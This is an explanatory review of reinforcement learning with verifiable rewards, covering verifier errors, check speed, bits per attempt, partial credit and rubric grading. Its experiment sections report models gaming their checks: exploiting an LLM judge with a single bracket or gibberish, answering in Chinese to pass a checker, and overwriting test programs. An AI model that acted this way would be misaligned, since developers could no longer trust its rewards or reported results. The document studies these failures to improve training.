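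Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the observed rewards, changes how much a given amount of noise affects training. In large groups, the average gap between the advantages of right and wrong attempts is (TPR − FPR)/σ. False positives on a hard task increase σ because they add rewards to groups that would otherwise have very few. The table compares three verifiers at a true pass rate of 0.1.

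| Verifier | TPR | FPR | Advantage gap | Share of the perfect verifier's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.0 | 0 | 3.33 | 100% |
| Misses right answers | 0.7 | 0 | 2.74 | 82% |
| Accepts wrong answers | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.45 | 43% |

The two faulty verifiers have the same TPR − FPR, but the one that accepts wrong answers slows learning far more. So "low noise" is too coarse a description for hard tasks, where the type of error matters as well as the amount.

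False negatives slow training more towards the end. When the model is nearly always right, a verifier that still rejects some right answers keeps giving different rewards to equally good answers in the same group. In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model, the remaining error then shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of training steps, compared with 1/*t*² for a verifier that never rejects a right answer. At this stage, cutting the error tenfold takes ten times as many steps with the flawed verifier and about three times as many with the other.

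Their title refers to the conclusion that random noise changes the rate of learning but not its final result, or "fate". This conclusion assumes training can continue for as long as necessary. Gupta and Joshi add that it also assumes no penalty for moving away from the starting model, although many developers include one. They note that experiments with such a penalty and a fixed budget have ended at lower accuracy.

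TPR also has to exceed FPR on each question, because GRPO compares attempts at the same question. If the answer key is wrong for one problem, the verifier rejects every right answer to it and rewards any attempt that matches the mistake. Training on that problem then makes the model worse at it, no matter how accurate the rest of the key is. Test suites have a similar weakness. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that weak suites in actual use have a TPR well above their FPR on average, but that their false positives are concentrated on particular tasks.

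### Errors that a model can find

The noise equation assumes that errors are random, with a probability that depends only on whether the answer is right. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these with systematic errors, which depend on some other property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to cause systematic errors by producing responses with that property, and if it does, the error rate changes during training. It cannot learn to cause random errors, because nothing else in its response affects their probability.

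Suppose the verifier is another language model that accepts every right answer, but also any response containing a certain phrase. On a hard question, one attempt in a thousand is right, and one in a hundred is wrong but contains the phrase. At the start, TPR is 100% and FPR is only about 1%, but the wrong attempts with the phrase get the same reward as the right ones and are ten times as common. Training makes the phrase more common, so the verifier accepts a growing share of the wrong answers. Eventually almost every attempt contains the phrase and almost every reward is 1, so the model stops learning from the groups.

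Rad and colleagues' model groups attempts into recurring types of solution. Among the types that the verifier accepts equally often, the one that was most common at the start displaces the others. Their analysis concerns correct solutions, but it should also apply to a trick that always passes, because GRPO rewards both equally. By the same reasoning, a trick is most dangerous on hard questions, where it starts out more common than the right method. A phrase that passes on every question has a further advantage, because training on each question reinforces it.

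An error rate measured before training gives little information about this danger. Egashira and colleagues found that even a false positive that was rare at first could cause training to collapse completely. A safer measure would have to cover what the model could learn to write as well as what it writes now. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found no theory of exploitable errors comparable to the one for random errors. They list this as the largest gap in the field.

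### Checks per day

Wei's second and third criteria, speed and scale, concern how much checking a developer can do. A verifier that takes five seconds per check can make 17,280 checks a day, while one that takes an hour can make 24. The table compares these with a three-year trial, such as a study of a diet. Its last two columns show how long each would take to check every attempt in a run the size of R1-Zero's, which had 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each. These figures exclude the time the model needs to write its attempts.

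| Length of check | Checks per day, one at a time | Checks per day, 1,000 at once | Whole run, one check at a time | Whole run, unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 17,280 | 17.3 million | 308 days | 14 hours |
| 1 hour | 24 | 24,000 | 607 years | 433 days |
| 3 years | 0.0009 | 0.9 | 16 million years | 31,200 years |

Scale, or running many checks in parallel, allows more attempts in each step, but speed still matters because the next step cannot begin until the model has learned from the last one. With 512 copies of the verifier, all the attempts in a step can be checked at once, so only a faster check can shorten the run further. This is why the three-year trial remains hopeless in the last column, even though that column allows any number of simultaneous trials.

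Developers could keep training the model while they wait for results, but those results would then describe attempts by an earlier version of the model. According to the essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), reinforcement learning on language models is very sensitive to such stale data, and even moderate delays can make training stall or become unstable.

A faster check also helps little once the attempt takes up most of the time. If the model takes several minutes to write each attempt, cutting the check from five seconds to one saves almost no time. The attempt is the slow part in Patel's argument about grindability. For some tasks, the attempt and the check are hard to separate. Carrying out a sales strategy, for example, is both the attempt and most of the check.

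### Bits per attempt

Information theory offers another way to measure signal. It counts information in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers were equally likely. A pass/fail result carries, on average,

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits

A pass/fail reward carries the most information, an average of one bit per attempt, when the pass rate *p* is 0.5. The GRPO update peaks at the same pass rate. At *p* = 0.01 the average is about 0.08 bits. A success then carries 6.6 bits because it is so rare, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure carries only about 0.014 bits. Graded rewards can carry more information, since a score from zero to ten tests passed could carry up to 3.5 bits if all eleven scores were equally likely.

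In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that RLVR is a very inefficient way to learn. In pretraining, the model predicts every token and learns from how well it did. Ord estimates that each token provides at most 16 bits of information early on and about 3 bits for most of training. In reinforcement learning, the model may write more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it receives a single bit. On long tasks for AI agents, Ord estimates that it may write more than a million. For the same amount of computing, the model therefore receives between a thousand and a million times less information than in pretraining.

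The 5.3 million pass/fail checks used to train DeepSeek's R1-Zero carried at most 5.3 million bits of information, or about 0.7 megabytes. At three bits per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain its base model carried about 5.5 million megabytes.

Ord names several weaknesses in the argument. The figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a model may learn much less from either kind of training. Partial credit could raise the limit for reinforcement learning. Some bits are also worth more than others, since success at a task matters more than the wording of a hasty internet comment. Ord tentatively concludes that reinforcement learning can take a model very far on the tasks it practises, but should produce fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with larger pretraining runs.

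*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, which its author labels speculative, builds a reply on the point about the value of bits. It argues that if bits per token determined how well training worked, a model should learn more from imitating its own successful attempts, where every token provides information, than from receiving one reward per attempt, but that in practice the model learns less. The proposed explanation is that almost all the bits in imitation concern wording that doesn't affect success, while every bit of the reward concerns success.

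Experiments with very small updates support the view that a few bits of well-targeted information can be enough. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI developer Thinking Machines, describes training with an adapter, a small set of added parameters that change while the original model stays fixed. The company calculated that one of its mathematics runs provided at most 320,000 bits, while its smallest adapter had 3 million parameters. As that calculation predicted, training the adapter worked as well as training the full model. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports that an update of only 26 bytes (208 bits) brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. An update that small cannot teach a model arithmetic from scratch, so the model must already have had nearly everything it needed, and training must have changed how it used that knowledge.

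Ord's figures are therefore a poor guide to whether RLVR will work on a particular task, but they are more useful for judging what it can add, which is a small but valuable change to a model that already knows most of what the task requires. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that developers need about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much computing when the model answers. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, objects that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast.

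### The missing criterion

OpenAI's guide requires that the model already succeed at the task sometimes, while Wei's list covers only how answers are checked. In Rad and colleagues' equations, a model whose success rate on a problem is zero never improves on it, even with a perfect verifier.

Finding a 128-bit encryption key is an extreme case of a task whose answers are easy to check but hard to find. Given an encrypted message and its original text, a program can test a proposed key in a fraction of a second. The result is objective and practically free of noise, and any number of computers can run tests at once. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and for a well-designed cipher no known method is much better than trying them one by one. A billion computers each testing a billion keys a second would need about five trillion years on average. A model that guessed keys would fail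 in every group of attempts, and each failure would rule out only the key it had tried.

The task of finding a 128-bit cipher key lacks a graded reward, and adding one would make it easy. If the verifier scored each guess by how many of its bits were correct, a simple program could change one bit at a time, keep the changes that raised the score, and find the key after about 130 checks. But only someone who already knew the key could build that verifier, because good ciphers are designed so that a nearly correct key produces the same kind of gibberish as any other wrong key.

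Like factoring, the key does not test the claim about tasks that meet all five criteria, but a more ordinary case does. Suppose a developer wants to train a model to write programs in a programming language that is absent from its pretraining data. The tests are objective, fast, easy to copy and accurate, and they give partial credit for each test passed. If no attempt follows the language's grammar, every program scores zero and the model learns nothing. The same tests would work well for a model given the language's manual, so the obstacle is the model's unfamiliarity with the language rather than a property of the tests.

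Rad and colleagues' result does not always hold in practice. Their equations treat each question separately, but a model uses the same neural network for all questions, so practice on easy problems can lead to a first success on a harder one. Developers can also supply examples before reinforcement learning begins. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes supplying such examples as a main purpose of "mid-training", when the model learns from text similar to the work it will later practise.

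The starting pass rate a task needs depends on how many attempts the developer can run. At a pass rate of 0.001, a single verifier that takes five seconds per attempt finds about 17 successes a day, while one that takes an hour finds one every six weeks. The expected number of successes is the pass rate times the number of attempts, so a very fast check can make up for a low pass rate, but not for one close to zero.

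## Training experiments that vary the quality and cost of the check

Researchers test a criterion directly by training the same model on the same problems several times and changing only the verifier. They have mostly used small open-weight models. They usually choose math problems, because a correct answer key lets them measure how much damage a corrupted reward does.

### Rewards reversed at random

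In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 57,000 mathematics problems. They reversed the reward on a random share of the problems, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0. They repeated the training with shares from 0% to 50% and tested each trained model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

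With correct rewards, accuracy rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, it still reached 72.02%. Training failed at 50%, where the reward has no connection with correctness. By the noise equation, reversing 40% leaves only a fifth of the signal, since TPR − FPR falls from 1 to 0.2, but accuracy fell far less. The effect of check quality on ease of training seems to have a threshold rather than be proportional, since little changed until the check was close to random.

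The starting figure of 5% makes the noise look less harmful than it was. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 41.6% for the same untrained model on the same test, and *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 64.6%. These differences probably come from prompts and answer formats, so much of the rise from 5% may only reflect the model learning to present answers in the expected form. Measured from 64.6%, the clean run gained 11 points and the noisy run 7, so the noise removed about a third of the improvement. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised evaluations of the same models, and argue that understated baselines inflate many reported gains.

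Tolerance to noise also varies between models and set-ups. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions, according to a review by Gupta and Joshi. The review also reports that in Plesner's experiments on programming problems, reversing the rewards of 10% of individual attempts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing those of up to 15% of whole groups lowered them by less than 2. In El Mansouri's experiments, which used a fixed training budget and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, random reversals lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. Noise can also damage other abilities. In Cai's experiments, noisy training in mathematics lowered a small Llama model's score on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, from 73.9 to 43.9.

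Randomly accepting wrong answers hurt training slightly more than randomly rejecting right ones, as theory predicts. Rad and colleagues trained models to write code, using verifiers that had the same TPR − FPR of 0.3. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the model scored 14.6 when the errors were mainly accepted wrong answers and 16.0 when they were mainly rejected right ones, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

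Errors in an answer key are more harmful than random reversals, because a wrong key rewards the same mistake every time. Lv and colleagues plotted 150 steps of 128 questions each, fewer than 20,000 of their 57,000 problems, so their model had little chance to practise any one reversed question repeatedly. Bridgewater's *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026), from the investment firm's AI group, challenges the idea that training tolerates bad data, including a report that entirely incorrect answers lowered performance by only 5%. The "incorrect" answers in such reports may not all be wrong. Gupta and Joshi relate that when Zhu built a faulty key from a model's own mistakes, 16.4% of the supposed mistakes were right. Wrong keys of this kind lowered scores by 1.5 points when they covered 10% of the problems and by 9.8 points when they covered all of them, which is still a surprisingly small drop for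 a reward that is meant to be always wrong.

### Rewards that carry no information

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 pretrained on extra mathematics, with five different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
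| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Any answer placed in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, yet training on them produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The effect was mostly limited to Qwen models. Llama models and OLMo2, from the Allen Institute for AI, usually stayed flat or got worse under the uninformative rewards. Even with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards had a clear advantage on the 2025 AIME, whose questions were written after the model's training data ended. The other rewards changed its score on that test by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

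Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, it did this in 65% of answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, but only about a third of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. To test whether the habit was responsible, the researchers skipped training and made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised accuracy to 64.4%, a gain of 15 points. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

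Random rewards could strengthen the habit because of GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how far a token's probability can move from its value when the model wrote the attempt. Without this rule, the effects of random rewards should cancel out, since they push each token's probability up as often as down. With a limit of 20%, once a probability has moved by more than that, clipping blocks further pushes in the same direction but still allows pushes back. A token with a probability of 0.85 can fall by 20%, to 0.68, but cannot rise by 20%, because that would take it above 1. Clipping can therefore block downward pushes on this token but not upward ones, so on average a token that was already likely becomes more likely. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave reliable gains. They left the mechanism open in the first version of their paper, but made clipping the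 main explanation in a revision of February 2026.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation, that Qwen had memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures dropped to 0% and 2%. Wu and colleagues then trained both models on randomly generated arithmetic problems that neither could have seen. Correct rewards brought steady improvement, random rewards did not, and reversed rewards quickly made the models worse.

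The arithmetic experiment does not fully separate the two explanations. Wu and colleagues found that the model was typically much less confident about tokens in the harder arithmetic problems, with probabilities near 0.5, where clipping has no strong upward bias. The new task therefore removed both the memorised answers and the confident habits that clipping reinforces. The explanations are compatible, since clipping can make memorised answers more common. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) combines a similar account with the hypothesis that uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's attempts are, and that the paper's own training data did not overlap with Qwen's.

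The effect also occurs in models other than Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompts included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. Since the reward was random in both cases, the difference must come from what the instruction brought out of the model.

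These results distinguish between bringing out an ability the model already has, which even a useless reward can sometimes do, and teaching the model which answers are right, which requires an informative reward. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that short training mainly brings out existing ability and that longer training adds a modest real gain in reasoning. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a model trained with an answer key solved 32 MATH-500 problems that it had previously failed in all four attempts, and lost 12 that it had solved. With random rewards, it gained 25 and lost 22. The net gain was 20 problems with the answer key and 3 with random rewards, so the verifier did teach the model something. But a higher score after RLVR is weak evidence that the verifier taught the model anything unless the researchers also ran a random reward for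 comparison.

### Verifiers that reject right answers

Real verifiers make systematic errors. Huang and colleagues examined three widely used programs that compare a model's answer with an answer key. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were right, but they accepted only 86% of right answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset. They typically failed to match equivalent answers written in different forms, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

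Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B twice, once with one of these programs alone and once with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model rechecking every answer the program rejected. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0% to 55.0% with the program alone and to 57.3% with both. Rejecting right answers had therefore reduced the gain by about a seventh. The gap remained after more training, which is evidence that such errors do more than slow learning down.

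Models can also adapt to what a verifier rejects. Gupta and Joshi mention a model that began answering in Chinese, which got past a checker that rejected English. Users who asked in English would presumably not want answers in Chinese.

### Verifiers that the model learns to fool

Huang and colleagues next tried to improve the second check by training the 1.5-billion-parameter model to judge answers. On a fixed set of answers that the program had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and it was right more often when it accepted an answer. But it was a worse source of rewards. After about 450 iterations, the reward rose sharply while ratings from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model used as an independent check, fell steeply. The model in training had learned to earn rewards by answering with a single character, such as "{", or a long string of gibberish. That model's best average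 score was 55.6%, little better than with the original program alone.

The accuracy test could not have predicted this, because ordinary attempts do not consist of a single bracket. Training made this rare kind of false positive common, so the verifier's accuracy fell even though the verifier had not changed.

A check can also become less accurate as the model improves, even if the model doesn't exploit it. Stronger models solve harder problems and write answers that simple rules cannot match to the answer key. They also make mistakes that are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without an answer key, caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

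Whether a model finds a weakness depends partly on its ability and partly on luck. Before its extra training, Huang's 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepted more than a fifth of the deliberate attacks in several categories, but no hacking appeared when it served as the second check. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was too weak to find the attacks. Gupta and Joshi describe ten training runs against a judge that gave yes/no verdicts. Five collapsed, mostly into empty answers within about 170 steps. They also report that, in Egashira and colleagues' experiments with planted errors, a verifier that always accepted answers containing "python" reduced true accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% in a clean run. When the verifier accepted the word only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

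Ordinary programs used as checkers can also be exploited. Helff and colleagues had models work out a general rule from examples, but the checker tested only whether the rule gave the right labels. The models learned to list the labels instead of finding a rule, and from about step 250 the reward rose without a matching rise in real performance. A stricter checker removed the problem. Khalifa and colleagues let models overwrite the test program. Two of eight models learned to do so from reinforcement learning alone. Six models were first trained to imitate solutions, 1.2% of which contained this kind of cheating. Two of the six then began cheating within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed.

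Loose tests do not always lead to hacking. Gupta and Joshi also report a run on simple programming problems whose tests let through many wrong programs. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged, and the false positives did not grow over 800 steps. This is probably because each gap in a test suite helps only with its own problem, whereas a model can repeat an empty answer on every question.

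Researchers have found some defences. Huang and colleagues used a judge that gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Occasional use of a fully reliable verifier also helps, but in Egashira's experiments, preventing collapse required using it on every second step. If the reliable verifier is expensive, this removes much of the saving from using a cheap one. A single overall score can also hide the damage. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares seven deliberately weakened verifiers with an exact check of the reasons behind each decision, and reports that a hacked model's aggregate accuracy concealed the padding in its answers.

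### Checks that can only reject

Many checks are reliable only when they find an error. A program that fails a test is wrong, but one that passes a few may still be wrong. Xu and colleagues call this one-sided verifiability and propose a training method that doesn't count passing a check as evidence of correctness.

Their method, Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), makes rejected attempts less probable and never directly rewards accepted ones. The penalty on a rejected attempt weakens once that attempt has become less probable than it was under the starting model. The penalty also scales with the share of attempts in the group that the check accepted. If the check accepts 4 of 16 attempts, the other 12 receive a quarter of the full penalty. If it accepts none, the method skips the group, because training on it would only move the model away from one set of failures and possibly towards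 another.

Xu and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on programming, logic puzzles and mathematics, using only partial checks. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts was right. Qwen3-4B solved an average of 46.9% of problems before training, 48.9% after standard GRPO and 52.9% after NOPO. Results for Qwen3-8B were similar.

The comparison looks different if the user wants a single answer. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, the smaller model solved these shares:

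| Attempts allowed | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |

GRPO does much better when the model gets one attempt, even though it treated every accepted program as correct. NOPO preserves more variety and does better when there are many attempts and, presumably, some way to pick out the right one. Both methods can therefore train usefully with a check that can't certify success, but the check has to catch errors. In the mathematics runs, the model checked its own answers and caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones, and NOPO gained only about two points over the untrained model.

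Li and Shi tested a different use of one-sided checks, adding penalties for destructive commands to the usual reward for success. On tasks in a computer terminal, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.66 violations per attempt instead of 3.71, and its low success rate did not clearly change. In a separate test with penalties and no reward for success, every run ended with a success rate of zero.

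### Partial credit

Some developers reward a program by the share of tests it passes. In the training that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) describes, for example, a program that passed 4 of 16 tests earned a reward of 0.25.

Li and Shi compared graded rewards with pass/fail rewards on formal algebra proofs. Lean, a program that checks proofs, verified each step, and the graded reward gave credit whenever a step reduced the number of goals left to prove. The table shows how long training took to reach a 90% success rate.

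| Model size and reward | Iterations to 90% | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, graded | 4.4 | 0 of 5 |
| 4 billion, pass/fail | 7.0 | 1 of 5 |
| 30 billion, graded | 5.4 | 0 of 5 |
| 30 billion, pass/fail | 8.5 | 3 of 5 |

A more cautious optimisation method prevented the failures with pass/fail rewards at 30 billion parameters, but training took 19.2 iterations. All the successful runs ended near 100%, so partial credit improved speed and reliability without raising the final level. Li and Shi report that their first single runs had suggested much larger benefits, which disappeared when they repeated the experiment.

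The same idea failed on software repair. Li and Shi wanted to reward each attempt by the share of hidden tests it passed, but early in training no attempt passed any, so the graded reward was as uninformative as the pass/fail one. They recommend sampling some attempts before training to see whether their scores differ.

Partial credit was nearly necessary in the arithmetic experiment by Wu and colleagues. The answers had many decimal places, so a pass/fail check almost never gave a reward and training tended to become unstable. Wu and colleagues instead scored each answer by its distance from the correct one. If the correct result was 8,586.0004, an answer of 8,586.5 earned about 0.75. Distance is a sensible basis for partial credit here because a small error often comes from incorrect rounding in an otherwise correct method.

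Graded rewards fail when the model can raise the score without getting closer to the goal. Lv and colleagues tried a reward that ignored answers and gave 0.025 for each use of phrases such as "first, I need to", up to 1. MATH-500 accuracy reached 70.21%, further evidence that the model already had much of the ability. Accuracy then declined because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space for an answer. Reward models that score individual steps have similar problems. Gupta and Joshi report that in Agrawal's experiments, training on such scores lowered a small model's accuracy on school mathematics from 71.1% to 31.2%. Using the step scores only when every attempt in a group had failed avoided this reward hacking.

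### Slow and expensive checks

Long evaluation times limited DeepSeek's use of reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1. For later versions, DeepSeek proposed either running evaluations in the background while training continued, at the risk of stale data, or using the tests to select good attempts for the model to imitate. Greenblatt's 2026 estimates of how well AI systems handle large software projects suggest that slow tests have not been a lasting barrier.

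Even a check that takes seconds can slow training. In Li and Shi's proof experiments, the graphics processor generated each step in milliseconds, then waited seconds for an ordinary processor to verify it, so it was in use less than 10% of the time. They addressed this by running many checkers for each graphics processor. For example, if a step takes 0.1 seconds to write and 2 seconds to check, one attempt keeps the graphics processor busy about 5% of the time, but about twenty attempts, each with its own checker, could keep it fully busy. This is practical for proofs because ordinary processors are cheap, but it would be much harder for a check that needs a laboratory or a person.

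Developers can also save slower checks for doubtful cases. The second check used by Huang and colleagues added 25.7% to training time and raised accuracy by 2.3 points. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar system, TinyV, that gained 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per step. A more accurate verifier is not always worth the extra time, though. One that classified answers far better than a standard rule-based program improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

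### Verdict on each criterion

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. The table lists Wei's five conditions and OpenAI's one.

| Criterion | Verdict | Small open models only? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Largely untested, because the main experiments used tasks with agreed answers | Yes |
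| Fast to verify | Plausible as a practical limit, but none of these experiments varied speed alone | No; DeepSeek reported the problem with R1, a large open model |
| Scalable to verify | Supported by engineering experience; parallel checks can make up for slow ones | Yes |
| Low noise | Too crude; models often tolerate random errors, but a rare error they can reproduce may ruin training | Yes |
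| Continuous reward | Helpful when attempts reach different stages, unnecessary for many tasks, and harmful if easy to inflate | Yes |
| The model already succeeds sometimes | Well supported; much of the gain in short training comes from abilities already present | Yes |

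## Training experiments on tasks with no checkable answer

The experiments so far had an answer key, a test suite or a proof checker. Medical advice, written proofs and essays usually have none of these. If Wei's criteria mark the limit of what reinforcement learning can train, it should do little for such tasks. But if failing the criteria only makes training harder, developers should be able to make progress by building a grader that stands in for the missing check, or by training on checkable tasks and relying on transfer, meaning improvement on tasks the model did not practise.

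### Rubric rewards

A rubric breaks the question "Is this a good answer?" into smaller ones that a language model can judge separately. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions. The method has four steps:

1. A strong language model reads a question and a reference answer, then writes a list of criteria, usually seven or eight. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
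2. The model in training writes 16 responses to the question.
3. A grading model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, compares each response with the criteria.
4. The training program turns the result into a reward between 0 and 1, and GRPO does the rest as usual.

One of the medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer is only about 150 mEq for that period, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm.

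The table scores two invented responses using the weights Gunjal and colleagues gave each label. Response A repeats the patient's values, describes the acidosis as severe and needing careful treatment, calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving the full amount. Response B is only "about 150 mEq".

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
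| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation, then the safer dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's data correctly | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Total out of 5.3 | | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Reward | | 0.38 | 0.36 |

A weighted sum lets several small merits outweigh one dangerous mistake, so the response with five times the recommended dose earns slightly more than the one with the right dose. A lenient grader that gave A credit for showing its calculation would raise A's reward to 0.51. A response that met every criterion would earn 1, so training would still favour good answers once the model wrote some.

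In a second version of the method, the grading model reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10, so it can let the dose determine the rating. This version did best overall. Gunjal and colleagues used it to train on conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that scores responses with rubrics written by physicians, and tested the result on 1,000 other HealthBench conversations.

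| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with no help for the grader | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the grader a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. Most of the benefit therefore came from having an expert's answer to compare with, a loose kind of answer key. The rubric's weights hardly mattered, since removing their labels raised the score slightly in a separate test.

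GPT-4o mini graded the responses both in training and in the main evaluations, so some of the gain may reflect that model's biases. GPQA-Diamond is a better test because its graduate-level science questions are multiple-choice, so a grader's biases matter little. On GPQA-Diamond, rubric training beat training on unaided ratings by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

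Later work applied rubrics both to tasks further from any answer key and to tasks that already had one. According to the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale, Rubicon, a system with more than 10,000 rubrics, raised a 30-billion-parameter model's results on humanities-focused benchmarks by 5.2 points without weakening its general reasoning. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* reports average gains of 7.0% in mathematics and 8.4% in chemistry over reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, although its method also guides the model while it explores. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which combining verifiable rewards for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

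### Grading against a reference answer

Many questions have an agreed answer, but simple rules cannot check responses against it. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) analysed exam data in which only 60.3% of mathematics problems had a single numerical answer that a rule could match. The figure was 45.4% across many subjects, including medicine, law and economics.

Su and colleagues used a language model as the grader. It takes the question, the reference answer and the end of the response, and outputs whether the two answers match. To grade with less compute, they trained a 7-billion-parameter grader on 160,000 verdicts from a model ten times its size. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with either the grader or a simple rule that checked whether the reference answer appeared in the response. The table shows the resulting test scores.

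| Training questions | Mathematics, rule | Mathematics, grader | Many subjects, rule | Many subjects, grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58.2% | 63.4% | 26.2% | 30.8% |
| 60,000 | 63.1% | 63.6% | 20.1% | 33.3% |
| 100,000 | 51.7% | 65.0% | 16.9% | 35.0% |

The model trained with the rule eventually got worse with more training, while the one trained with the grader kept improving. The large model used to train the grader also scored the final tests, which may have favoured the model trained with the grader. But its judgements agreed closely with GPT-4o's, so this probably explains only part of the 18-point gap. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2026), the later conference version, reports that the approach also generalised to seven benchmarks unlike the training data.

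Some methods don't use a grader. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that rule-based checks don't extend naturally to fields such as law, healthcare and business, and that grading models have their own problems. They instead reward reasoning by how likely it makes the reference answer. Suppose a question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and the reference answer is "ethanol". If the model gives that word a probability of 0.3 after one chain of reasoning and 0.6 after another, the second chain gets twice the reward. This method suits short answers better than long ones, because a long answer can take many equally good forms, and even excellent reasoning gives any particular wording a tiny probability.

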